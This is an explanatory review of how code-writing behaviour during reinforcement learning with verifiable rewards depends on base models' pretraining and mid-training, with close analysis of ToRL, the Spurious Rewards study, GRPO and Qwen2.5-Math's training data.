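# How far tool use that emerges in reinforcement learning depends on the base model's pretraining and mid-training

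## What does a base model bring to reinforcement learning with tools?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Developers can connect such a model to tools, which are outside programs such as a Python interpreter or a search engine, and then train it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. In many of these experiments, the score depends only on the final answer. Developers don't reward the model for writing code or show it how, yet a growing share of its answers contains code as training goes on. Researchers often call this behaviour emergent. It is hard to tell how much of it came from the reward and how much the model had already learned in earlier training, because both change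 the model's next-token probabilities.

### Training stages and model families

Training begins with *pretraining*. The developer takes a network whose parameters, its adjustable numbers, are random and trains it to predict the next token across a very large and broad corpus. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the result a base model and describes it as generally not yet suited to practical use. It can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The stages that adapt it for use are called post-training.

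Many developers now add a stage called *mid-training* between pretraining and post-training. It keeps the next-token objective but uses a smaller, selected mixture, often rich in mathematics, code, question-answer pairs or instructions, with enough general text to keep the model from losing what it learned in pretraining. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Meta gave new datasets 30% of the weight for Llama 3 and its ordinary pretraining blend 70%. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training. A *base model* has gone through pretraining, and mid-training if there was any, but not instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

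Pretraining uses far more tokens than mid-training. *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) gives token counts for a family of small models that the Allen Institute for AI releases with their training data. The largest, with 2.7 billion parameters, was trained on 5.07 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in mid-training (about 2% as many), and another 100 billion to teach it to handle long inputs.

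Before reinforcement learning, a developer may add a *cold start*, a short round of supervised fine-tuning in which the model imitates example solutions that include tool calls. Because this teaches tool use by demonstration, researchers who want to isolate the effect of the reward have to skip the cold start and begin from a base model.

Most of the early experiments begin from a handful of open-weight families, whose parameters anyone can download:

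- Qwen2.5 is Alibaba's general-purpose family of 2024. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion tokens of pretraining and base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.
- Qwen2.5-Math takes Qwen2.5 base models and continues next-token training on over a trillion tokens of mathematical web text, code snippets, exam questions and synthetic question-answer pairs, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, describe.
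- Llama 3 is Meta's family of 2024, with a largest version of 405 billion parameters.
- OLMo 2 is an earlier Ai2 family. Its specialised mid-training data was mostly synthetic, by Tu and colleagues' account.

Yang and colleagues call the extra trillion tokens pretraining, but under the definition above they are mid-training. Tu and colleagues would reserve "mid-training" for a stage that deliberately carries over the original data proportions and learning-rate schedule. The label matters less than the fact that a Qwen2.5-Math base model has already been trained on a great deal of mathematics containing code.

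All of these models are now old. Alibaba has since released Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, followed by the flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that Alibaba is keeping Qwen4-Max's parameters private, so outside researchers cannot run their own reinforcement learning on it. They can download the smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 4 December 2026), but its adjustable reasoning effort shows that it has already been post-trained. Meta followed Llama 3 with Llama 4 in 2025. Ai2's *Olmo 3* introduced the successors to OLMo 2 in November 2025, and Olmo 3.1 followed a month later.

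A newer model's training data may include chats, worked solutions or records of tool use even if the model is called "base". Qwen's card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base describes the model as "pre-trained only" but lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training", and adds that Qwen trained the control tokens that mark turns in a chat. The card for the older Qwen3-4B-Base lists only pretraining. The post-training entry may have been copied from the card of the finished model.

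### How a reward changes the model

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer with a known correct one and sets the reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines this reward as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Intermediate steps, whether algebra or Python, get no score of their own.

The algorithm in most of these experiments is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO drops the second network and compares attempts at the same problem with one another. One round goes like this:

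1. Sample a group of $G$ complete responses, called *rollouts*, to one problem.
2. Score each rollout, giving rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's *advantage*.
4. Raise the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage, and lower it in rollouts with a negative one.
5. Repeat with fresh rollouts from the updated model.

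Step 3 as a formula is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group has no effect on the model.

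Step 4 needs one more quantity. The rollouts come from the model as it stood before the update, so GRPO tracks how far each token's probability has moved since then. For token $t$ of rollout $i$, write $y_{i,t}$ for the token and $h_{i,t}$ for everything before it, including the problem. The *probability ratio* is

$$\rho_{i,t}(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}$$

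where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the current parameters $\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the probability when the rollout was sampled. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to maximise the clipped objective, here in the form that Chen and colleagues use:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t} \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

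The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token in a successful rollout had probability 0.50, raising it past 0.60 no longer increases the objective. This keeps a single batch from moving the model too far. Because the ceiling scales with the old probability, it may also favour tokens that were already likely. The original version in *DeepSeekMath* also divides each rollout's sum by its length and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Later versions often omit one or both.

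Because $A_i$ has no index $t$, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a correct rollout contains a Python program, training raises the probability of the program's tokens along with all the others, whether or not the program contributed to the correct answer.

### Executed tool use and code reasoning

In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in this way, with a Python interpreter connected. When the model finished a block of code, the system paused generation and ran the block in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash could not harm the training run. The system inserted the printed result after the code, and the model continued from there to a final answer or another program. If the code failed, the model got the last line of the error message. By default the system ran only the first program in each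 response, largely because execution was slow. A training step took an average of 118 seconds with no programs allowed, 237 with one and 288 with two.

The interpreter's output appears in the model's context, but Li and colleagues left those tokens out of the training objective so that the model, which did not write them, would not be pushed to memorise particular outputs. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME24, a set of only 30 competition problems. That is about 14 points, or about four problems, more than a model given the same kind of training without an interpreter.

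That loop is *executed tool use*. *Code reasoning* can look nearly identical on the page, but the model writes a program, writes the output it predicts, and continues as though the program had run. The reward trains the model on the predicted output too, because the model generated those tokens like any others.

How much a model loses by predicting a program's output instead of running it depends on the program. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, consider a problem whose solution requires the value of an idealised hash function, one whose outputs are effectively random. A model with the tool can compute the value, but a model without it can only guess, and a guess at an $m$-bit value is right with probability $2^{-m}$, or about one in a million at 20 bits. They also give the more everyday example of a loop over ten million numbers, which takes a few dozen tokens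 to write as code but would overflow any context window if worked through in prose. For a short sum, the model may well predict the output correctly, and it then gets the same score as if it had run the code.

The distinction also affects how to interpret a rising *code rate*, the share of responses that contain code. When an interpreter runs the code, responses that include it can earn more reward because the code computes things the model gets wrong by itself. This can't explain the rise if the code is never run, so there must be another cause.

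### "Emergent" strategies and the odds of sampling them

Li and colleagues write that their model's tool behaviours "emerge without explicit instruction". They mean that the model saw no demonstrations in a cold start, that the default reward took no account of code, and that the behaviours became more common during training. The code rate rose from 40% to 80% over the first 100 steps.

The prompt, however, asked the model to combine natural-language reasoning with programs. The curve also started at 40%, in a model whose earlier training data included code snippets alongside mathematics, so the reward explains at most the doubling from that level. Li and colleagues also describe other behaviours as emergent, such as repairing a program after an error message or checking a hand-derived answer by running code. They illustrate these with single transcripts from late in training, which cannot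 show how often the base model already did the same. The word "emergent" describes when a behaviour became noticeable, and it applies equally whether the reward taught the model something new or made an existing behaviour more frequent, which is called *elicitation*.

How often the base model shows a behaviour matters because GRPO learns only from rollouts the model produces. Let the behaviour's *prior* $p$ be the probability that a base-model rollout shows it under the training prompt. The chance that at least one of $G$ independent rollouts shows the behaviour is then $1-(1-p)^G$. Li and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per problem in batches of 128, or 2,048 rollouts per step if the batch size counts problems.

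| Prior | Groups of 16 with at least one instance | Expected instances in 2,048 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99.97% | 819 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.2 |

At a prior of 0.4, nearly every group contains rollouts with and without code, so training can compare their rewards on almost every problem. At 0.0001, the behaviour appears about once in five steps. Larger groups help only in proportion to their size. With 64 rollouts per problem, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the shares of groups containing the two rarer behaviours rise to 47% and 0.64%.

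Turning up is not enough, either. The rollout also has to score better than its group's average, so a rare strategy that the model executes badly will lose probability when it does appear. Developers already select their training problems with something like this in mind. For the reinforcement learning of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, Yang and colleagues kept only problems on which 2 to 5 of 8 sampled answers were correct. Below two, in their view, the model lacked the basic ability to learn from the problem. (That model had also had its cold start, on tool-assisted solutions to roughly 395,000 problems.)

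Lin and Xu restate a theorem from earlier work that RLVR can never find a correct solution if the base model assigns it zero probability. This rules out very little, since a language model gives almost any string of tokens some minute probability. In practice, the limit depends on how many rollouts a developer can run. The prior also changes during training. Rewarding short, simple programs may make longer ones more likely, and a behaviour that began at a probability of 0.0001 may reach 0.01 some hundreds of steps later, so the table describes the first steps of a run better than the last. Researchers separately dispute whether training takes a model beyond what its base version could already do with enough attempts, and they usually test this by giving both models many tries at each problem.

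The arithmetic holds for any model, but the prior has to be measured for each one. Li and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5-Math, so their 40% code rate can't be assumed for Llama 3 or OLMo 2, let alone for Qwen3.5 or Olmo 3.

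## How much code were the models already writing before they were rewarded for it?

ToRL's starting code rate of about 40% was measured on one set of problems with one prompt. Li and colleagues drew their training problems from three public collections of competition mathematics. They dropped proofs and any problems whose answers a program could not check reliably. From the remaining 75,149, they selected 28,740 with a balanced spread of difficulty. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer −1, which has the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0 after GRPO's normalisation.

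ToRL's trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. That score is weak evidence by itself that the model had learned to use a tool, because Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached the same score from the same base model without an interpreter in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) later retested both models in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, sampling 16 answers per problem. ToRL's model averaged 37.9% on AIME 2024, against 31.3% for Liu and colleagues' model. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, at 29.2% against 10.4%. The interpreter probably accounts for a good part of that lead, though the two teams also trained on different problems and used different versions of GRPO.

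ToRL reports a headline average of 62.1% over five benchmarks for its 7-billion-parameter model, but the five scores it lists average 56.1%. With the corrected average, the model leads Qwen's own tool-using model of the same size by 8.7 points, not the reported 14.7.

### What the prompt asked for

In ToRL, Li and colleagues say they chose their prompt so that the model would produce reasoning with code blocks. The prompt includes the sentence "Please integrate natural language reasoning with programs to solve the problem above", which Qwen recommends word for word for tool use on its model card for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. So the model had an explicit instruction to write programs, but none about when a program would help, how to respond to an error, or whether to check an answer by a second method. The claim that abilities emerged without instruction is more plausible for those behaviors.

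The prompt also didn't mention an interpreter. In ToRL, a program ran only after the model wrote the heading that opens an output block below it. Nobody had told the base model to write this heading, so any program that ran in the first few steps ran because the model already tended to follow code with its output. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported the same tendency in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python in 65% of its answers without being asked for code or connected to an interpreter.

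Oddly, the model wrote code more often without a request than with one. The two teams used different problems and may have counted code differently, but the text around each problem may also matter. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's official chat format. ToRL's prompt opens with two sentences describing a conversation between a user and an assistant. The prompt DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero opens with the same two sentences.

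Liu and colleagues measured how much such wrappers affect Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning:

| Prompt format | Average accuracy over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 38.2% |
| Qwen's chat format | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek's R1 format | 0.0% |

The R1 format also asks for special tags around the reasoning and the answer, which ToRL's prompt does not, so the zero can't be applied to ToRL. But Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that an unsuitable format can wreck a model's reasoning at the start, and that reinforcement learning then rebuilds it. If ToRL's prompt lowered the initial code rate in this way, some of the rise from 40% to 80% came from the model recovering a habit it would have shown under another prompt.

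In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, even a meaningless prompt of LaTeX placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's baseline accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 19.4 percentage points over Qwen's default prompt. This experiment and Liu and colleagues' both measured accuracy, and neither reports how often the model wrote code under each prompt.

Bai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an interpreter, and its code rate was above 85% from the early stages of training. Their prompt for eliciting code tells the model that it may write Python if needed, and that an executor will run the code and return the result. This wording may have raised the rate a lot, but they also used a different algorithm and different problems, and allowed two tool calls per response at first and four by the end. The rate may also have already risen a little, since "early" need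 not mean the first step. They suggest that the model adapted easily because mathematical models are typically trained on a lot of code.

How often a model writes code before reinforcement learning therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. In a run that starts at 85%, the reward can account for an increase of at most 15 points, compared with 40 in ToRL. Separating the effects of the model and the prompt would require running the base model, before reinforcement learning, on one set of problems under several prompts and counting the programs it writes. This would take very little compute compared with a training run.

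### What changed during training

Doubling the rate of code use from 40% does not take much reinforcement. Suppose one choice early in the response determines whether the model writes code, and it chooses code with probability 0.4. With a clipping limit of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops favouring further increases at 0.48 in the first round of updates. If each round reaches its limit, the next three limits are 0.58, 0.69 and 0.83, so four rounds are enough to double the probability. In real responses, a program could begin at many points, and most updates are smaller than this, but ToRL had 100 steps.

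The share of programs that ran without an error also rose throughout the period that Li and colleagues plotted, and it was higher in correct responses than in incorrect ones. They take this as a sign that working code contributes to right answers. That may be so, but hard problems also tend to produce longer programs and wrong answers, which would give the same correlation.

In a variant of the 1.5-billion-parameter run, Li and colleagues also subtracted 0.5 from the reward of any response whose code failed. Accuracy did not improve, and they suspect that the penalty pushed the model towards programs too simple to solve the problem. In the main runs, the programs became more reliable even though only the final answer was rewarded. Bai and colleagues also saw the success rate of code rise for about 100 steps, but it then declined steadily as they allowed more tool calls. Accuracy kept improving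 during the decline, so a falling success rate does not necessarily mean that the model is getting worse at using code.

Li and colleagues list self-regulation of ineffective code among the behaviours they call emergent. They found increases in both the share of programs that the interpreter executed and the share that the model wrote before giving its final answer. A simpler explanation than self-monitoring is that training favours responses with early programs, because a program written before the final answer can turn a wrong answer into a right one, while one written afterwards usually comes too late to affect the reward. This would happen whether or not the model represents any of its code as ineffective.

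The remaining behaviours concern what the model does with the interpreter's output, and here Li and colleagues offer two transcripts:

- In the first, the model evaluates a polynomial by Horner's method (a way of doing so with few multiplications), receives an indexing error, rewrites the program and obtains the right value.
- In the second, it works out by hand which numbered balls a person has drawn, writes a program to check, gets a different set and adopts the program's answer.

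The polynomial transcript contains two executed programs, although the default setting allowed only one per response. It presumably comes from the variant with a limit of two, which raised average accuracy by about 2 points. In a default run, the model could read an error message and rewrite its program, but the system would not run the new version. It then had to predict the output or finish in prose, so it had little chance to learn from experience how to repair code.

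Bai and colleagues counted how often this sort of repair happens. They sampled 960 responses from their trained model on the two AIME sets:

| | Correct responses (345) | Incorrect responses (615) |
|---|---|---|
| Every program ran | 60.6% | 36.0% |
| The last program ran | 65.5% | 40.2% |
| Earlier failure, last program ran | 4.9% | 4.2% |

The last row is the difference between the two above it. The model recovered from a failed program in roughly 17 correct responses and 26 incorrect ones. Such recoveries are uncommon, and nearly as frequent in incorrect responses as in correct ones. These figures describe the model after training, and without the same count for the base model, it's unclear whether the reward produced the behaviour.

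Liu and colleagues found self-reflection, such as "wait" followed by a second attempt, in nearly every base model they examined, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) attributes the reflective behaviour of Qwen2.5 base models to the large amount of synthetic data they were pretrained on. Reflecting in prose is different from responding to an interpreter, but Bai and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without further training, an interpreter and a prompt describing it. Given many attempts per problem, it solved more of the problems at least once than their trained model did. It could evidently already write programs and use their results, but less dependably than the trained model.

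In these runs, the reward made code more frequent and more likely to run, and moved it to a more useful place in the response. Bai and colleagues also saw responses become much shorter early in training, which they interpreted as a switch from working in prose to calling the interpreter. These changes are substantial, but for each one the base model already produced examples for the reward to select from. Checking and repair are the most likely to be newly learned, but neither team measured how often the base model did them.

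### What Qwen has disclosed about the training data

The models' habit of writing code may come from their training data. Yang and colleagues describe two successive corpora. The first, built for Qwen2.5-Math's predecessor, Qwen2-Math, has 700 billion tokens. They used a trained classifier to gather mathematical web pages, then had the chat model Qwen2-72B-Instruct extract and refine question-answer pairs from these pages and write new ones. The second, built for Qwen2.5-Math, has over a trillion tokens. It adds more web documents, books and code repositories, along with synthetic data from a stronger model, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct.

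| Data | Where it entered | Amount disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical web text, books, exam questions, code | Base model | Over 1 trillion tokens in total, including the synthetic pairs |
| Synthetic question-answer pairs | Base model | No separate figure |
| Step-by-step solutions in prose | Fine-tuning of the Instruct model | 2 million English and 500,000 Chinese samples |
| Solutions that call a Python interpreter | Fine-tuning of the Instruct model | 190,000 annotated and 205,000 synthesised problems |

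A base model trained on so many question-answer pairs has already had something close to instruction tuning. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues also found that the Qwen2.5 base models they tested always attempted an answer when given a question with no template, whereas a typical base model often just continues the text. They suspect that the Qwen team joined questions directly to their answers in the training text.

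The documentation for Qwen2.5-Math, including Qwen's announcement, places interpreter-assisted solutions only in post-training. That would leave ordinary code and synthetic answers as the source of the base model's habit of writing code, but the technical report allows for another source. Its introduction says that Qwen2-Math-Instruct learned only from English step-by-step solutions. However, its account of the second corpus describes the teacher that wrote the synthetic text as "further post-trained with the steps described in Section 3", which include interpreter-assisted solutions. A teacher trained on these could have written similar solutions into the base model's corpus. The phrase may instead refer only to the teacher's ordinary post-training. Samples of the synthetic text would settle this, but Yang and colleagues print none.

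Shao and colleagues conjecture that the base model saw many code-assisted solutions before reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't check this directly. Qwen released the models and its evaluation scripts, but Yang and colleagues don't disclose the proportions of the training mixture, what share of the synthetic answers contain Python, or whether the programs are followed by their printed output. They also don't report how often the base models write code, and they tested those models only with worked examples in prose.

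General-purpose Qwen2.5 is not a clean comparison either. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* reports that its pretraining included data from both Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, a sister family for programming. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) lists source code, text that mixes prose with code, and the pretraining corpus of Qwen2.5-Math among the Coder data. Qwen2.5-Math started from the general Qwen2.5 base models, so it was trained on some of its specialised data twice. Qwen also added two control tokens for tool use to the whole Qwen2.5 series, but their presence in the vocabulary does not show that the base models were trained on them.

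The training stages named on the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 model cards are not enough to tell whether the models had trained on question-answer pairs and code. Even a card that lists only pretraining doesn't rule this out, because Yang and colleagues used that label for a corpus full of both.

Bai and colleagues applied their method to a newer model, Qwen3-8B with its extended reasoning mode switched off, which reached 61.5% on AIME 2024. That version had already been post-trained, so even its first responses would not show what Qwen3 had learned in pretraining.

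## Why do Qwen math models write more code when the rewards are random?

In ToRL, an interpreter ran the model's programs, so writing code could earn the model more reward. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math base models of the same two sizes, 7 and 1.5 billion parameters, without an interpreter, and in some runs with rewards unrelated to whether the answer was right. The models still wrote more code, and their MATH-500 scores still rose.

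The proposed explanation is that the 7-billion-parameter model already usually solved problems by writing code, and that GRPO tends to make a model's usual behaviour more frequent even when the reward carries no information. The measurements support the first claim well. It is less clear how much of the accuracy gain comes from the extra code, and the study's own results suggest that a good deal of it has other causes.

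Shao and colleagues released the study in June 2025 and revised it in February 2026 for that year's ICML, a machine-learning conference. The headline gains are the same in both versions. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version, but attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping rule in the revised abstract.

### Five rewards, from correct to random

The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems with known answers. Each training step used 64 problems with 16 rollouts apiece, and the model's parameters changed eight times per step. Shao and colleagues kept these settings fixed and varied the rule for the reward, which was always 0 or 1. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and its accuracy after 300 steps depended on the rule as follows:

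| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain in points | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its answer is correct | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| Incorrect label | its answer matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | it contains a non-empty answer box, whatever is inside | 13.8 | 63.2% |

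The incorrect-label run used only problems on which the base model's most common answer was wrong, so its training problems were probably also harder. Shao and colleagues offer two reasons why rewarding wrong answers might help. Many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so a response that matches one may contain mostly sound reasoning. A response must also end with a readable answer to match a label, so the reward partly works as a format reward.

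In their slides, Shao and colleagues reject the idea that random rewards favour code simply because most responses, and so most rewarded responses, contain it. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so a response that gets 0 loses probability just as a response that gets 1 gains it. Suppose 10 of 16 responses contain code and each response has an even chance of getting 1. On average, five code responses become more likely and five become less likely, while the six prose responses split three and three. These changes cancel for both styles, so any steady drift must come from something other than the reward. Shao and colleagues argue that it comes from clipping.

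Shao and colleagues also tested reward probabilities other than 0.5. At 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points in each case, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups contain any reward, so roughly one of the 64 groups in each step affects the model. When the probability was zero, accuracy did not change.

Some of the gains depend on when training stopped. Under the format reward, the model reached 71.4% at step 150 but finished at 63.2%. Under the random reward, it was at 65.0% at step 150 and improved later. The smaller model also gained from random rewards, but only after about 100 steps. The published figures also changed between drafts. In May 2025, Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an account by the co-author Nathan Lambert, gave gains of 24.6 points for ground truth, 19.8 for format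 and 15.8 for random. The finding that a random reward helps holds across all of these changes, but the ranking of the weaker rewards does not.

The gains are far smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 15.3 points from ground-truth rewards and just over 10 from each of the format, incorrect-label and random rewards. On AIME 2025, which was released after the model, ground-truth rewards still worked clearly better than the others, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. These sets are so small that 10 points is three problems and 4.5 points is little more than one. Shao and colleagues averaged eight attempts per problem but still treat differences below about two points as possibly meaningless. They suspect that the 2025 problems are less similar to what the model learned in pretraining. Other researchers suspect contamination, meaning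 that the model had already seen the older problems. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the dispute as unresolved.

### A program that nobody runs

One MATH-500 problem asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), in simplest radical form. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes down the distance formula, substitutes the coordinates, and announces that it will compute the result in Python. Its program ends like this:

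```python
distance = math.sqrt(dx**2 + dy**2)
print(distance)
```

Below the program, the model writes the output 10.816653826391969. It predicted those digits without running the program, and they are correct to 14 decimal places. Interconnects reports that OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, got about eight places of a similar decimal right without tools, and that a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model got the fourth place wrong.

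The problem requires a radical, though, so the decimal doesn't answer it. After the program, the model simplifies $\sqrt{117}$ to $3\sqrt{13}$ by ordinary algebra. The program served at most as a check. One transcript can't show how common this is, but it does show that a response can include code and reach the correct answer without depending on the code.

A second problem asks for 999 in base six. The model wrote a suitable program but predicted its output as 4323, when the right answer is 4343. Shao and colleagues then changed the number to 1000, 998 and 100, and the model wrote a program and got the right answer each time. When they reworded the question as one about counting objects with only the digits 0 to 5, the model recognised it as a base-six conversion but wrote no code. Working in prose, it got 999 and 998 right and 100 wrong.

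Whether the model writes code therefore seems to depend on how a question is worded as well as on the mathematics it requires. Shao and colleagues suggest that the model writes code when a question resembles training examples that had code in their solutions. This is a plausible guess, but the evidence comes from only three rewordings of a single problem.

### The code rate during training

Shao and colleagues count a response as code reasoning if it contains the string "python". By this measure, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 responses that used code rose from 65% to around 90% within 15 training steps under most of the rewards. Under random reward, it rose more gradually but reached 95.6%.

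With ground-truth rewards instead of random ones, the code rate rose sharply at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in prose. By step 150, it was below its starting level.

For each reward, Shao and colleagues plot how many problems the model solved in each style at step 150, and how accurately. The table combines those figures into overall accuracies for code and prose:

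| Reward at step 150 | Code rate | Accuracy with code | Accuracy in prose | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Random | 82.0% | 61.7% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| Format | 93.2% | 71.0% | 76.5% | 71.4% |
| Incorrect label | 86.0% | 72.1% | 82.9% | 73.6% |
| Majority vote | 72.4% | 74.0% | 82.6% | 76.4% |
| Ground truth | 47.4% | 73.8% | 82.1% | 78.2% |

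The most accurate of the five trained models wrote the least code. So even a model with a strong habit of writing code can score high without a high code rate, though this does not mean that code was harmful.

Before training, responses with code were more than twice as likely to be correct as responses in prose, but after 150 steps under any of the five rewards, prose responses were more accurate. This is partly because the model was by then using prose on fewer and perhaps easier problems. That can't fully explain the reversal under ground-truth reward, where the model solved 263 of the 500 problems in prose, up from 175.

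### Which problems improved

Shao and colleagues also sorted the 500 problems by the style the model used before and after training, and worked out how much each group contributed to the net gain in correct answers. On average, 58.3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain came from problems on which it had switched from prose to code. For the smaller model, the figure was 78.7%.

The 58.3% is an average over five very different runs. Converting the plotted percentages back into numbers of problems gives the share for each reward separately. (Three of the group sizes printed for the random run repeat those of the incorrect-label run and do not add up. The figures below use the sizes that match the run's totals, and the five shares then average to 58.3%.)

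| Reward | Net gain in correct answers | Share from problems switched to code | Gain on switched problems | Gain on problems kept in prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78 | 82% | +45.1 points | +48.5 points |
| Format | 110 | 75% | +54.6 points | +34.8 points |
| Incorrect label | 121 | 59% | +55.0 points | +39.1 points |
| Majority vote | 135 | 50% | +57.1 points | +51.8 points |
| Ground truth | 144 | 25% | +50.0 points | +60.2 points |

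With random rewards, most of the improvement comes from problems where the model switched from prose to code. With ground-truth rewards, those problems account for a quarter of the improvement, and the largest share, 43%, comes from problems the model answered in prose both before and after training. So the idea that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model write more code fits uninformative rewards much better than ground-truth rewards.

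The last two columns also complicate the account for the uninformative rewards. Accuracy rose by similar amounts on problems where the model switched to code and problems where it stayed in prose, but it should have risen much more on the first group if switching were what made answers correct. Under random reward, accuracy on the problems kept in prose went from 45.5% to 93.9%. The comparison is rough because that group has only 33 problems, which were already easier for the model. Still, something other than code was improving those answers, and it probably improved answers on the switched problems too. The 58.3% is therefore the share of the gain that occurred on switched problems, and the share caused by switching may be much smaller.

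### How much can switching explain?

A simple calculation gives a first estimate. The base model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies with code and in prose, weighted by how often it used each:

$$0.65 \times 60.9 + 0.35 \times 28.0 = 49.4$$

(In the first version's table, the accuracy in prose is 35.0% instead of the 28.0% in the text. With 35.0%, the total would be 51.8%. The plotted counts also support 28.0%, since 49 of the 175 prose answers were correct.)

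Now suppose that random reward raised the code rate to 95.6% and changed nothing else, so that both accuracies stayed the same:

$$0.956 \times 60.9 + 0.044 \times 28.0 \approx 59.5$$

That is a gain of about 10 points, roughly half of the 21.4 that Shao and colleagues observed. On this estimate, writing code more often cannot explain the whole improvement.

The estimate also assumes that a problem the model now solves in prose would have a 60.9% chance of success if it switched to code. The two accuracies don't justify that assumption, because the model chose the style itself and did not choose at random. Several things could produce a gap between 60.9% and 28.0% even if code had no effect on correctness:

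- The model may write code mostly on problems that it finds easier, such as those that come down to a routine computation.
- A question that closely resembles the training data may prompt the model to write code and also be one it already knows how to answer.
- A response that goes wrong early may never reach a program. If the model starts in prose and repeats the same line until it runs out of space, the response counts as a wrong answer in prose.

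Some evidence supports the last of these. Shao and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5-Math models repeat themselves more than Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and that answers with code often avoid this repetition. With Qwen's default prompt, 21% of the base model's responses also had no final answer that the grading program could read. Training that fixes both problems would steeply raise the accuracy of answers written in prose, as happened under all five rewards.

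Measuring the effect of code would require having the model solve the same problems with and without code. The interventions come closer to this than the averages do.

### Forcing, rewarding and forbidding Python

In the simplest intervention, which requires no training, Shao and colleagues made every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 64.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 36.2% to 60.4% for the smaller one.

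With the forced opening, the larger model scored 64.4%, higher than the 60.9% it scored when it chose to write code. If the opening didn't change its accuracy on problems where it would have written code anyway, its accuracy on the rest must have risen from 28% to about 71%, so it was evidently able to solve many of them. Using 71% instead of 60.9% for the switched problems raises the earlier estimate from 10 points to about 13, or three fifths of the gain from random reward.

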